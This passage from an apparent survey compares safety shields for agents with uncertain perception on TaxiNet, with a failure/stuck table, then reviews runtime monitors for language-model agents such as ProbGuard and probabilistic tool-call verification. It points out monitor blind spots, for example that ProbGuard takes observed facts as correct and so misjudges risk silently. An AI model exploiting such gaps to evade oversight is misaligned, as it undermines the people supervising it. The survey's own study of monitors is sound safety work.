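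The envelope was too slow for CartPole and Refuel. On TaxiNet it took 83 milliseconds per decision on a server processor, compared with 21 milliseconds for the sampled beliefs and 0.009 for the single belief. Sampling still worked on Refuel, where it took 384 milliseconds per decision. But a shield based on samples can permit an action that the exact set would block, so it has no safety guarantee.

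Scarbro and Mangal tested the conformal shield separately, on a version of TaxiNet with simulated perception data. The table again gives the percentages of failed and stuck runs at the setting with the fewest failures.

| Shield | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5 / 85.5 | 15.5 / 84 |
| Envelope | 32 / 46 | 39 / 41 |
| Single belief | 47 / 15 | 56 / 3 |
| Sampled beliefs | 48 / 26 | 47 / 29 |

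The conformal shield had the fewest failures because it stopped most runs. At a lower confidence level it never got stuck, but about 75% of runs failed. (The paper gives 200 runs for every entry, but the confidence intervals it prints for the three belief-based shields match 100.)

All these experiments assume the dynamics are exact. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles the opposite case, in which the agent sees the state but has to learn the transition probabilities from samples. It finds that shields built on point estimates of those probabilities can violate their safety requirement, and uses sets of possible models instead. A shield for an agent with both uncertain sensors and uncertain dynamics would need intervals on both.

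### Monitors for language-model agents

Researchers have begun to build probabilistic monitors for language-model agents that call software tools or control robots. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the state of an agent and its surroundings by a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It learns a Markov chain over these descriptions from recorded runs, and intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. The monitor takes the observed facts as correct and does not track hidden states, so a wrong reading of the stove would make it look up the risk of the wrong state without any warning.

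In tests with a simulated household robot, adding warnings to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe runs from 40.6% to 14.1%, but completed tasks also fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks, much as a strict shield leaves runs stuck. Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, although by their own analysis, certifying a household model requires at least 530. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety on such agents, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

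*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using a belief set. Its monitor checks each tool call against a security policy whose facts are uncertain, such as whether a message contains confidential data. The monitor uses bounds on the probability of each fact, some of them from Clopper–Pearson intervals, but makes no assumption about how the facts are correlated. It computes an upper bound on the probability of a violation over all joint distributions consistent with those bounds. In one example, two messages are confidential with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. A filter that checks each against a threshold of 0.5 allows both. The probability that at least one is confidential is 0.59 if the two are independent and can be as high as 0.70, so a monitor that applies the threshold to the combined risk blocks the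 call. This set of distributions differs from a belief set in that it describes uncertain facts about a recorded run rather than a hidden state that changes between observations.

Other systems for language-model agents do not use belief sets. *PrefixGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of failure from the actions and observations so far, and uses a finite automaton to help explain its warnings. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) tracks hidden states with a single Bayesian belief, which a separate program updates and passes to the language model to improve planning. It does not block actions. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a monitor that uses one probability distribution to infer hidden risk levels for an AI system's data, hardware and models, and they demonstrate it only on an illustrative example. None of these systems computes a worst case over the beliefs that different schedulers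 would produce.
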